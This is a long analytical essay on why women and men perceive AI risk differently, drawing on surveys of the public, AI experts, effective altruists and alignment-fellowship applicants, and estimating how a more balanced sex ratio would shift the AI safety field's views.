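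Some evidence suggests that risk-dismissing men are more willing to let others bear risks. In Flynn and colleagues' survey, 32% of the white men who rated risks low agreed that society could impose very small risks on individuals without their consent, compared with 21% of everyone else. But white men also gave lower ratings to threats to themselves and their families, so they seem to discount danger in general. For example, suntanning produced one of the largest gaps between white men and everyone else, although fair-skinned people are the most likely to get skin cancer from it.

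The evidence on control is also mixed. White men's preference for managing risks themselves fits the critics' account, as do some white men's fears about gun control and business taxes. However, Swedish men rated uncontrollable catastrophes lower than women did. White men also rated asteroids, the hazard closest to human extinction on Satterfield and colleagues' list, lower than the other groups did. Men might still react differently to a machine that competes with them for power, which an asteroid doesn't do. That is conjecture, as is the idea that clever people fear superintelligence because they would lose their status.

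Polls offer a little support for the idea that men discount AI's ordinary harms but take loss of control seriously. American men are more positive than women about AI in general. Men and women are about equally likely to name it as a probable cause of human extinction, though ranking questions may hide a real difference. Within the field, AE Studio found that women were slightly less inclined than men to think of alignment as controlling AI, but its sample included only about a dozen women.

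Researchers could test the critics' account more directly by recruiting men and women with similar technical training and giving each person one of four descriptions of an AI failure. The system would either make a mistake or escape human control, and the victims would either resemble the reader or belong to another group. If the critics are right, the men would be less troubled than the women by mistakes that hurt other groups, and this gap would shrink or reverse when the system escaped control.

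Identity-protective cognition may affect the field in a way that has little to do with gender. Alignment researchers' jobs and reputations depend partly on AI being dangerous, so they have a motive to accept evidence of extinction risk, just as the heads of AI companies have a motive to dismiss it. Women who join the field acquire the same motive, so recruiting more of them would not remove this source of bias.

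## Why women see more risk in AI than men do

Women might see more risk in AI than men because they dislike gambles more, because AI threatens them more, because they are less familiar with it, or because they worry more about harm to other people. Researchers have tested all of these explanations on attitudes to AI, so their results are more useful here than studies of pesticides or nuclear waste. But most of this research concerns jobs and chatbots, and its findings may not apply to how people see the risk of extinction.

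### Risk aversion

The most direct test is *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*, which Borwein, Magistro and colleagues published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. According to the University of Oxford, most of the same team had already found a gender gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work across ten rich countries. Beatrice Magistro told Caltech that this earlier work "couldn't fully explain why" women were more sceptical.

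For the new study, the team surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, using a YouGov panel of volunteers. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are just below the midpoint, so even women, on average, disagreed very slightly that the risks outweigh the benefits.

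The researchers measured risk aversion by asking respondents to choose between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classed anyone who took the sure money as risk-averse. More women than men took it. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, men and women who chose the gamble saw similar risk in AI, and a clear gender gap appeared only among people who took the sure money.

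This result links the gap to risk aversion, but the link can't just be that more women are risk-averse. If it were, risk-averse men and women would rate AI the same, and they don't. The difference in ratings between risk-averse people and risk-takers would also have to be implausibly large. For example, if 75% of women and 60% of men took the sure money, risk-averse people would have to rate AI more than three points higher than risk-takers do for that difference alone to produce a half-point gap.

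The lottery may be too crude a measure of risk aversion. Someone who would accept $600 instead of the gamble and someone who would refuse anything below $950 both count as risk-averse. If the women who took the sure money were more like the first person and the men more like the second, risk aversion could explain more of the gap than the survey shows. The question is also about money, so Nelson's objection that gender differences in risk-taking vary between settings applies too.

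### The experiment on jobs

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about an employer considering generative AI and was told the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported adoption about equally. Support fell faster among women as the chance fell, and at 30%, average support was 2.63 out of five for women and 2.98 for men.

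Men and women saw the same odds, so the gap at 30% is unlikely to come from women being more pessimistic in their job forecasts. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty" (*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*).

However, the experiment made the outcome worse as well as less certain. A 30% chance of net job gains is bad news for workers, and an outcome is more uncertain at 50% than at 30%. Women may have reacted more strongly because they care more about job losses or expect to suffer more of them. A better test of risk aversion would compare a guaranteed gain of 50 jobs with an even chance of gaining 100 or none, since both average 50 jobs.

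The researchers also assigned the odds at random, but they couldn't randomly assign risk aversion. The experiment therefore shows that worse odds reduce women's support more than men's, but not which trait is responsible. The same doubt applies to the results on regulation. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women became more supportive of government intervention as the outlook for jobs worsened, while men's views barely changed. Risk aversion could explain that response, but so could expecting to be among the first to lose a job.

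### Exposure to job losses

Women hold a large share of administrative and clerical jobs, which AI may automate early. Borwein and her co-authors used education as a rough measure of exposure, assuming that people with degrees can adapt more easily. They checked their results against estimates for particular jobs. People without degrees saw more risk in AI than graduates did. Among those without degrees, women were also more exposed than men because of the work they do.

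Exposure seems to explain only part of the gap, because women still saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) reports that this was also true of women whose jobs AI is likely to complement and women whose jobs it could automate. Among risk-averse people, exposure affected men's ratings slightly more than women's. We would expect the opposite if women were unusually sensitive to threats to their own jobs.

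The researchers call risk aversion and exposure the two key drivers of the gap, but their results don't show what percentage of it each explains. The gap disappears among risk-takers, which suggests that risk aversion matters a great deal. It remains within each level of education, which suggests that exposure matters less. But education is a rough measure of exposure, since men and women with the same level of education could have very different jobs.

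The gap extends to uses of AI that have little to do with office work. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that men saw significantly less risk than women in medical diagnosis by AI, driverless cars and AI generally. Driverless cars mainly threaten the jobs of professional drivers, most of whom are men.

### Harms that fall mainly on women

Sexual deepfakes, whose victims are nearly all women, give women a reason to fear AI that most men don't have. Euronews (2026) lists both these deepfakes and AI-related redundancies among the harms that have disproportionately affected women. The threat can also affect how women who haven't been victims view AI, since anyone with a few photographs of a woman could make a deepfake video of her.

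Some evidence suggests that women are especially worried about what other people will do with AI. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults and measured several kinds of fear separately. Women scored higher than men on fear of surveillance and misuse (3.49 against 3.27 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to learn about AI, while men scored higher on discomfort with using AI systems themselves (2.91 against 2.70). These differences are small, and one of the misuse questions was about secret monitoring of society, which is a different concern from deepfakes.

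Deepfakes are unlikely to be the main reason for the gender gap, because they can't easily explain why women see more risk in driverless cars or are less likely than men to expect AI to make workers more productive. They may have more effect on how women rank AI's harms. If so, an AI safety field with more women might give sexual deepfakes more attention even if its members were no more worried about AI overall.

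### Familiarity

People often fear what they don't know, and American women used to have less experience with chatbots than men. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew Research Center that they had used one. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they had. Pew changed the question slightly between the surveys, and in 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, though people who hadn't are unlikely to have used one.

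Women in the 2026 survey were still only half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society. If women distrusted AI mainly because they hadn't tried it, most of that gap should have disappeared by then.

Having tried a chatbot shows little familiarity with AI, though, and men are still more familiar with it by other measures. In the 2026 survey, men were more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%), and to feel very confident using chatbots (22% against 15%). So familiarity could still explain the gap in perceived risk if it takes regular use to change people's minds.

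*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) tested this by asking 2,002 British adults to place themselves on a scale from 0 (AI will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm). People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 19 points higher than everyone else. But men still scored about seven points higher than women with the same pattern of use, age, education and politics. Men were also less likely to worry about the risks.

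Based on these figures, if men were ten percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots every week, this difference in familiarity would add about two points to the seven-point gap, or roughly a fifth of the total. Even this estimate may be too high, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

Men and women may also draw different conclusions from using the same product. Nearly equal shares of men and women use chatbots, but 35% of men told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, compared with 25% of women. More practice won't close the gap if women find the tools less useful, or if men overestimate how much the tools help them.

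### Anxiety about AI

Psychologists have studied the gap as a difference in anxiety. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) surveyed 335 adults, nearly all Italian. Women averaged 4.00 and men 3.52 on a seven-point scale of anxiety about AI. Women also reported using AI less and knowing less about it, and the difference in self-rated knowledge (2.99 for women, 4.17 for men) was larger than the difference in anxiety.

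Anxious people tended to have less positive attitudes, but the link was about twice as strong among men as among women. Women were clearly less positive about AI than men at low levels of anxiety, but the difference was smaller at high levels. Anxiety alone therefore doesn't explain why women are less positive about AI, and reducing everyone's anxiety might even widen the gap in attitudes. Once the researchers adjusted for anxiety, use and other factors, people who said they knew more about AI were no more positive than people who said they knew less.

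People can score high on the anxiety scale without expecting AI to cause a disaster. One item measures whether learning how an AI product works makes the respondent anxious, and someone could agree with that while thinking AI perfectly safe. Anxiety can also coexist with trust. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* found that women were more anxious about AI than men (3.47 against 3.22 out of five) but trusted it about as much.

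### Concern for other people

Women may also be more troubled by harm that AI does to others. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, argue that such worries partly explain why women use AI less. They analysed a British government survey with 9,172 respondents across 2023 and 2024, in which 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. This gap was larger among people who named certain risks. The figures below are for 2024.

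| Group | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly | Women's share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% | 52% |
| Named mental health as a risk | 13.9% | 33.4% | 57% |
| Named data privacy as a risk | 11.8% | 21.0% | 49% |
| Named climate impact as a risk | 18.7% | 27.8% | 48% |
| Named job losses as a risk | 11.9% | 18.7% | 54% |

The figures for mental health support the argument less than they appear to, because men account for most of the difference. Women who worried about mental health used AI about as much as other women did, while men who worried about it used AI far more than other men. Some of these men may worry because they have seen how heavy use affects them. The group who worried about mental health is also small, with about 280 women and 210 men.

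The climate figures fit the argument even less well, since women who worried about AI's effect on the climate used AI more than the average woman. The privacy figures fit better, since women who worried about privacy used AI somewhat less than other women, while men who worried about privacy used AI no less than other men.

Women in this survey were also no more likely than men to name climate or privacy as a risk, but they named mental health and job losses slightly more often. If women's distrust of AI came from a general concern for society, we would expect them to be more worried about the climate too.

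Stephany and Duszynski also built statistical models to predict who used AI weekly. A combined measure of worry about the four risks was the second most useful predictor for women aged 18 to 35 and the fifth most useful for men of that age. The ranking shows that knowing about people's worries improved the prediction, but not whether worried people used AI more or less.

Stephany and Duszynski also matched people from the 2023 survey with similar people from 2024 and looked at pairs in which the later respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society. Among adults aged 18 to 35 in these pairs, AI use was 20 points higher in 2024 for women and 16 points higher for men, a small difference. Stephany and Duszynski warn that none of this shows cause and effect. Using AI could have made people more optimistic, rather than optimism leading them to use it.

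An American study reported in The Washington Times (2025) found that women were more concerned than men about ethics, fairness and transparency when employers use AI to make decisions. This could reflect concern for others, or women could be worried about themselves, for example that biased hiring software would hurt their own job applications.

Pew's survey better separates worry for others from worry for oneself, because Pew asked about AI's effects on both society and the respondent personally. The gender gap in negative expectations was almost the same for both, whereas it should have been wider for society if women worried mainly on other people's behalf.

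### Which explanations could apply to extinction

Unequal exposure to harm is the easiest explanation to set aside, because extinction would kill men and women alike. Women's greater exposure to other harms could still affect how they see extinction risk by making them distrust the companies that build AI, but American men and women distrust those companies about equally.

Risk aversion could matter more, though it would affect what people want to do about the danger rather than how likely they think it is. This fits Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, in which women were more supportive of a pause than men but probably no more likely to choose AI as the main threat to human survival. If the field had more women, risk aversion might increase support for slowing AI down without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

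People who use chatbots tend to be more positive about AI in general, but hearing the case for extinction risk may make people more alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

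The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so these percentages are weak evidence about the public. But if men have heard more about AI, they may also have heard more about extinction, which would raise their estimates relative to women's. That could help explain why women's greater pessimism about AI in general doesn't show up when pollsters ask people to name the most likely causes of extinction.

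General knowledge of AI doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that women who knew more about AI were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity if they scored low on right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for obedience and traditional values), but more likely to if they scored high.

Concern for others could give women a stronger motive to prevent extinction, especially if that concern extends to future generations. But it is an equally good motive for working on discrimination or job losses, so it doesn't predict which risks women would choose to study. The evidence that women worry more than men about AI's effects on society as a whole is also fairly weak.

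Uğur and Dursun's survey, which asked about fear that AI would act against human control, comes closest to a direct test. Women averaged 3.10 out of five and men 2.95. But the researchers compared men and women on nine scales, and nine independent comparisons have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the difference was no longer significant.

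Several of these explanations should also matter less among people who might join the AI safety community. A woman with a doctorate in machine learning probably knows as much about AI as her male colleagues and has similar job prospects, though she might still be more risk-averse or more anxious. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns* found a gender difference in anxiety about AI even among engineering and information technology students in Jordan, although gender accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

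## Whether men and women inside the field hold different priorities

Members of the AI safety community decide what it works on, so their views are better evidence about its priorities than the public's. Few people would join unless they already took AI risk seriously, so any gender gap in the public's views might be much smaller or absent among members.

Nobody appears to have published AI safety workers' estimates of extinction risk separately for men and women. The available evidence comes from AI experts in general, effective altruists, applicants to a research fellowship and one small survey of alignment researchers.

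### How selection can remove a gap

Suppose people's estimates of the danger from AI follow a bell curve, with women's average 0.2 standard deviations above men's. Suppose also that only people at least two standard deviations above the men's average are alarmed enough to work on the problem. About 3.6% of women and 2.3% of men would meet that threshold. Among them, women's average would be only about 0.02 standard deviations higher than men's. The gap almost disappears because most people above a high threshold are only slightly above it, whatever their gender.

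Selection makes the views of men and women in the field more similar only on the questions that determine who joins. Nobody needs a particular opinion about animal welfare or research methods to work in AI safety, so men and women in the field could agree about extinction risk and still differ on those subjects.

People in or near the field hold very different views from other experts. Before the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. Some of the difference comes from two years of progress in AI, and some from wording, because the Harvard question asked about "unimpeded" AI development. Even so, a tenfold difference suggests the event attracted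 people who were already worried.

Similar differences exist among AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI safety researchers' average agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was 4.71 out of five, while academics and engineers both averaged below four. The safety researchers' average is so close to the top of the scale that it leaves little room for men and women among them to differ on that question.

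### AI experts in general

The best evidence on potential recruits comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report. Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, of whom 74% were men and 21% were women. It also asked 5,410 members of the public many of the same questions.

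| View | Male experts | Female experts | Gap | Men in public | Women in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | −27 | 22% | 12% | −10 |
| AI will be bad for the US over 20 years | 12% | 23% | +11 | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | −23 | 15% | 7% | −8 |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | +13 | 46% | 55% | +9 |
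| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 81% | 64% | −17 | 31% | 18% | −13 |
| I will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | −28 | 18% | 9% | −9 |

The gaps are wider among experts than among the public on all these questions. With about 210 women in the expert sample, chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to eight points, but not one of 27.

The gender gap in optimism is smaller among the public than among experts partly because so few members of the public are optimistic. Only 22% of men in the public expected AI to be good for the country, so the gap there couldn't reach the 27 points found among experts. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect a good effect. Female experts were nearly twice as likely as male experts to expect a bad effect, while women in the public were only about 1.2 times as likely as men. Still, more female experts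 were positive than negative, and as many expected an equal mix of good and bad as expected mostly good.

These results count against the idea that women are wary of AI because they don't know it well. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, and all of them worked on AI or did research related to it.

Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information. Men and women were about equally worried about job losses and impersonation. The gap on bias and data misuse is some of the best evidence for the critics' charge about emphasis, because both are central subjects in AI ethics. 27% of female experts thought that the designers of AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts.

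The difference between the men and women may reflect which conferences they attended. The researchers recruited from large technical conferences such as NeurIPS and from conferences on ethics and fairness. If the women came disproportionately from the ethics conferences, they would be more worried about bias than the men even if men and women at each conference agreed.

The difference in how many men and women work on ethics is unlikely to explain the whole gap in optimism. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men worked on ethics, a 27-point gap would require ethics researchers to be 90 points less likely than other experts to expect a good effect. The type of employer explains even less. Among experts at private companies, 63% were positive, compared with 55% at universities, so employer could account for at most eight points of the gap even if every man worked for a company and every woman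 for a university.

A more serious limitation is that only 12% of the people on the researchers' list completed the survey. If worried women were more likely than worried men to answer, the true gap would be smaller.

None of these questions was about extinction. The survey did ask whether AI would cause major harm to humans, and 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought this extremely or very likely, but the report doesn't compare men's and women's answers. Among the machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, men gave AI safety research a lower priority than women did. Both surveys suggest that, among technically trained people outside the safety community, men are less worried than women.

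### Priorities in effective altruism

The pattern looks different in effective altruism, where most people already accept that AI is dangerous. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analysed how about 3,000 respondents to the 2022 EA Survey rated causes from one (should receive no resources) to five (should be the top priority). They averaged each person's ratings for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks into a longtermist score, then subtracted the person's average rating for two near-term causes, global poverty and mental health. A positive result means the person favours longtermist causes.

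Men favoured longtermist causes over near-term ones more than other respondents did, in a multiple regression that adjusted for age, ethnicity, student status, country, year of joining and engagement with EA. Multiple regression estimates how one trait relates to an outcome among people who are alike in other measured respects.

The gap in priorities could arise because men rate AI risk higher than women do or because they rate poverty and mental health lower. Elsey and Moss report that men gave lower ratings than women did to near-term causes and to animal welfare. They mention somewhat lower ratings of longtermist causes among older people and Americans, but no such difference between men and women. So the gap probably comes mostly from women's greater support for near-term causes.

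Moss and Schmiess report in *EA Survey 2020* that, among respondents highly engaged with EA, men and others gave similar ratings to longtermist causes. At every level of engagement, respondents who weren't men gave higher ratings to near-term causes than men did.

The 2024 survey, with about 1,850 respondents, is more useful for AI because the researchers analysed each cause separately. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, Ballan reports that women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did. She does not report a gender difference for AI risk. A gap of 0.2 points on the five-point scale would probably have stood out in a survey of this size, so any difference over AI risk is likely to be small.

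Respondents also said how they would divide EA's resources. Men gave slightly more than women to longtermist causes, but the difference by level of engagement was much larger. Highly engaged respondents gave these causes 38.9% of resources, compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents.

Male machine-learning researchers give AI safety a lower priority than their female colleagues do, while male effective altruists lean towards the group of causes that includes it. Both findings can be true because the two surveys asked people to compare different things. The machine-learning researchers judged whether their field should pay more attention to safety. The effective altruists chose between AI safety and other causes, such as treating depression or preventing malaria. A woman could be more worried about AI than a man is and still think that malaria deserves more of EA's money.

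### Risk neutrality and long shots

Some of the difference in which causes men and women favor may come from their attitudes to uncertain benefits. A risk-neutral donor would prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000 lives to saving one life for certain. Research to prevent extinction often resembles the gamble, while buying malaria nets is closer to the certain benefit.

In the 2022 survey, men were more likely than others to endorse being roughly risk-neutral and to be comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects. They were also more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. Elsey and Moss report that people who agreed with these four ideas tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower. Agreement with the ideas was much less related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear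 security.

This is the most plausible way a male majority could have pushed effective altruism towards AI risk, but the effect is probably modest. Moss reports a correlation of 0.46 between agreeing that the long-term future matters most and favouring longtermist causes. If men scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on that idea, the correlation would imply that they favour longtermist causes by about 0.14 standard deviations more. Many women in EA also accept these ideas, and many men don't. Overall, 37% of respondents endorsed risk neutrality and 41% rejected it.

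Risk aversion could therefore make women keener to slow AI down but less keen to spend a career on AI safety, because that is also a gamble. Someone who dislikes both gambles might support a pause on AI and donate to malaria charities.

A reader of the 2022 results offered a different explanation, that people who are further from suffering find it easier to favour longtermist causes. This resembles Rumman Chowdhury's argument that men who fear an AI apocalypse have few troubles of their own. It fits the finding that men and white respondents leaned slightly more towards longtermist causes. But women also rated animal welfare higher and were more inclined to think that ants can feel pain. Women are no closer than men to the suffering of animals, so a broader concern for others, or less attachment to long shots, may explain the pattern better.

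Men were also less likely to say that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. Men in the movement may be less open to outside views, as critics could argue, but they may also have already known the others' arguments or mostly met people who agree with them. The last explanation would apply especially to men if the men they meet tend to share their priorities.

### Adjusting for engagement

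All the regressions adjust for engagement, which is sensible if the aim is to compare similar people, but it can hide part of the difference between men and women. If men are more likely to become highly engaged, and engagement leads people towards longtermist causes, then gender affects priorities through engagement. A comparison of equally engaged men and women would miss that effect.

Any gender difference the regression misses in how people would divide resources is unlikely to be large. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women were highly engaged, and men and women at each level of engagement divided resources as respondents at that level did in 2024. Men would give 35.2% to longtermist causes and women 33.4%. Because the regression controls for engagement, it would show no gender difference, although the actual difference would be 1.8 percentage points.

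The problem is worse if people's priorities affect how engaged they become. Someone who favours AI safety can find many jobs through EA and may come to feel highly engaged, while someone who works on global health outside the movement may not. A reader of the survey made this objection, arguing that engagement reflects working directly in EA more than commitment to doing good. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but replied that people who had pledged part of their income to charity also leaned towards longtermist causes.

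If priorities do affect engagement, more women who favoured near-term causes would have remained on the edge of the movement, making highly engaged women an unusual group. Comparing them with highly engaged men would understate how much men and women differed when they first encountered EA. Rethink Priorities could help by publishing each gender's average ratings with and without the adjustment.

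### People who changed their minds or left

Members' views can also converge after they join. Rethink Priorities found in the 2019 survey that 42% of effective altruists had changed which cause they focused on since joining. Of those, 57% (about a quarter of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty. Most who switched moved towards protecting the long-term future. If women start out more supportive of near-term causes, more of them have a reason to switch, and the gap between men and women would shrink even if nobody left.

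Some people do leave over such disagreements. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2020*, one reader said they knew many people who lost interest as the movement shifted its focus to the long-term future. The survey team replied that differing priorities were the second most common reason people gave in 2019 for becoming less interested in EA. The team also noted that, among the most engaged respondents, those who joined earlier were less supportive of near-term causes than recent recruits. We would expect this pattern if supporters of those causes had been leaving, but the team pointed out that it was much weaker among less engaged people, who should find it easier to leave.

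Departures can make a disagreement between men and women look smaller than it was. Suppose 100 women and 100 men join the movement, and 50 of the women and 30 of the men put near-term causes first. If 60% of these near-term supporters leave and everyone else stays, near-term supporters make up 29% of the remaining women and 15% of the remaining men. The gap falls from 20 points to 14, and the movement is left with 82 men and 70 women.

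The same process should be stronger in AI safety, because the field is narrower. A woman who thinks mental health deserves more money can work on it and remain an effective altruist, but she is unlikely to work in AI safety. So agreement between the men and women in AI safety today doesn't show that the field would have chosen the same priorities if everyone who disagreed had stayed.

That people left doesn't mean they were right, or that gender was the reason. A movement that concentrates on a few causes will lose supporters of other causes. To find out whether this affected women more than men, researchers would need to survey former members about what they wanted the movement to do.

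### Methods and research topics

Among people who work on AI safety, the reported differences between men and women are mostly about how to do the work. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than male ones to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. They were more likely to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. AE Studio suggested that, because of these differences, the field might benefit from recruiting more women.

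The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If six of 12 women agree with a statement, the margin of error runs from about 22% to 78%. More than 55% of all respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary. If 55% of the men agreed, 11 of the 12 women would have to agree for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. AE Studio also asked about many other subjects, so a few gender differences would probably appear by chance.

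MATS has better data on research topics. It compared the interests of men and women among 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. The ratio of men to women who applied at the time suggests that about 190 were women, roughly 15 times as many as in AE Studio's sample. Interpretability had the largest gap in interest towards men, and AI governance had the largest towards women. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another.

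These applicants had not yet gone through MATS's selection or had time to leave the field, so their answers are less distorted than those of established researchers. But they may have chosen topics partly to improve their chances of a place, and they had already decided that AI safety was worth applying for.

MATS suggested that the differences could come from what people had studied, since men are a majority in software engineering and physics, while women make up about 60% of people in the humanities. For example, suppose 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants have technical degrees, and half of those with technical degrees and a tenth of the others want to study interpretability. Then 42% of the men and 34% of the women would choose it, even though men and women with the same kind of degree were equally interested.

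In that example, a 20-point difference in training produces only an eight-point difference in interest. Training could explain a larger gap only if the men's and women's degrees differed more, or if people with technical degrees differed much more in their interests from people without them. MATS could check this by comparing men and women who studied the same subject.

Educational background seems to explain women's interest in governance better than their interest in cooperative AI. Governance draws on law and politics, which many people study without learning to program. Cooperative AI often involves game theory and experiments with machine-learning systems, so a humanities degree is less obviously a reason to choose it. MATS pointed out that women's interest in cooperative AI also fits AE Studio's finding about coexistence. Each result only hints at a difference in priorities, and the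 two together are stronger evidence than one alone. But AE Studio's is very weak, and being interested in cooperation between AI systems isn't the same as doubting that people should control them.

Differences over these topics need not affect which risks the field takes seriously. An interpretability researcher looking for signs of deception inside a model and a governance researcher drafting rules for its release may both be trying to prevent the same disaster. If more women had joined early on, AI safety might have produced more policy papers and fewer studies of neural networks but given extinction the same attention. To support their charge about emphasis, critics would need evidence that women in the field are more interested in present-day harms, and neither dataset provides it.

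### A more direct comparison

The best existing data for comparing the priorities of men and women in the field may be in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. In late 2025, participants estimated the chance that each of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, would lead to different levels of harm within five years. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The researchers counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, for example, as catastrophic.

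The researchers have made their data public, so comparing men's and women's rankings would be easy if the files include gender. With so few women on the panel, a gap of less than about 0.27 standard deviations on any one risk could easily be due to chance. Chance alone would also produce a statistically significant difference on about one of the 24 risks, so an overall pattern, such as women rating all the present-day harms higher, would be more convincing than a gap on a single risk.

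The participants' initial answers would be the most useful, because a gender gap at the start could have narrowed as they read one another's reasons.

MATS could run a larger test by asking all applicants to estimate the probability of extinction, rank AI's harms and state their field of study. Its summer 2026 applicant pool was large enough to detect a gap between men and women of about 0.11 standard deviations. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would show whether selection brings men's and women's views closer together. Surveying everyone again two years later, including those who had left the field, would show whether people who disagreed were more likely to leave.

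## How much a different sex ratio would change the field's views

Recruiting more women into AI safety would probably change the field's average opinion only modestly, even if men and women in the field disagree. The change depends on how much women's share rises and how much their views differ from men's.

### The composition effect

Call women's share of a group f, men's average view M and women's average view W. The group's average is (1 − f) × M + f × W. This equals M + f × g, where g is the gender gap (W − M). If women's share rises from f0 to f1 and nobody changes their mind, the average moves by

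(f1 − f0) × g

This is the composition effect. The formula works for averages and for the percentage of people who hold a view, but not for medians.

The table applies this calculation to a group whose share of women rises from 10%, roughly the share in alignment research, to 50%. The first three rows use the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of the American public, and the last two use McClain and colleagues' survey of AI experts. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since neither survey sampled the AI safety community.

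| View | Men | Women | Group with 10% women | Group with 50% women | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: AI will be bad for society | 36% | 43% | 36.7% | 39.5% | +2.8 |
| Public: AI will be good for society | 22% | 11% | 20.9% | 16.5% | −4.4 |
| Public: AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% | 59.0% | 63.0% | +4.0 |
| Experts: AI will be bad for the US | 12% | 23% | 13.1% | 17.5% | +4.4 |
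| Experts: AI will be good for the US | 63% | 36% | 60.3% | 49.5% | −10.8 |

Raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would shift the group's overall opinion by 0.4 times the gender gap, so a ten-point shift requires a gap of 25 points. None of the public gaps in the table is that large, but the gap in optimism among experts is. In a group with the experts' views, the same change in sex ratio would turn a clear majority of optimists into an even split.

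Alignment research is a long way from having equal numbers of men and women, though. If women's share of the field only rose to 17.3%, their share of new American doctorates in AI, the proportion of researchers in the field who think AI is advancing too quickly would rise by 0.7 points, based on Pew's figures.

The formula also limits how much a shortage of women could have inflated the field's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose the men's average estimate is 20% and every woman thinks extinction is impossible. The average would be 18% in a group with 10% women and 10% in a group with equal numbers of men and women. Even in this extreme case, balancing the sexes would cut the estimate by less than half. A critic who thinks the field's average is ten times too high needs another explanation, such as the arguments that attract people to the field or the influence men and women have on one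 another's views.

### Women who would join

These calculations overstate the effect if women who join the field differ less from the men in it than women in general differ from men. This could happen if the field selects for people who already worry about AI. If such selection halved the gap on every question, it would also halve every change in the table.

Selection can even reverse a gap. Adams and Funk (2011), in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's publicly traded companies in 2005, when women held about 17% of board seats. Of the 1,796 people surveyed, 628 responded. Studies of the general population usually find women more averse to risk than men, but the female directors were slightly more willing to take risks than the male directors and cared less about security and tradition. As in the wider population, the women still put more weight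 on the welfare of others and less on power than the men did.

Adams and Funk suggest several reasons why women at the top of a male-dominated profession might resemble the men there. Women who dislike competition may stay away, men may promote women who think as they do, and women may adapt to their colleagues. All three could happen in AI safety. If women in the field were also more comfortable with risk than the men, recruiting more of them might slightly weaken support for a pause on AI, the opposite of what one would expect from the public polls.

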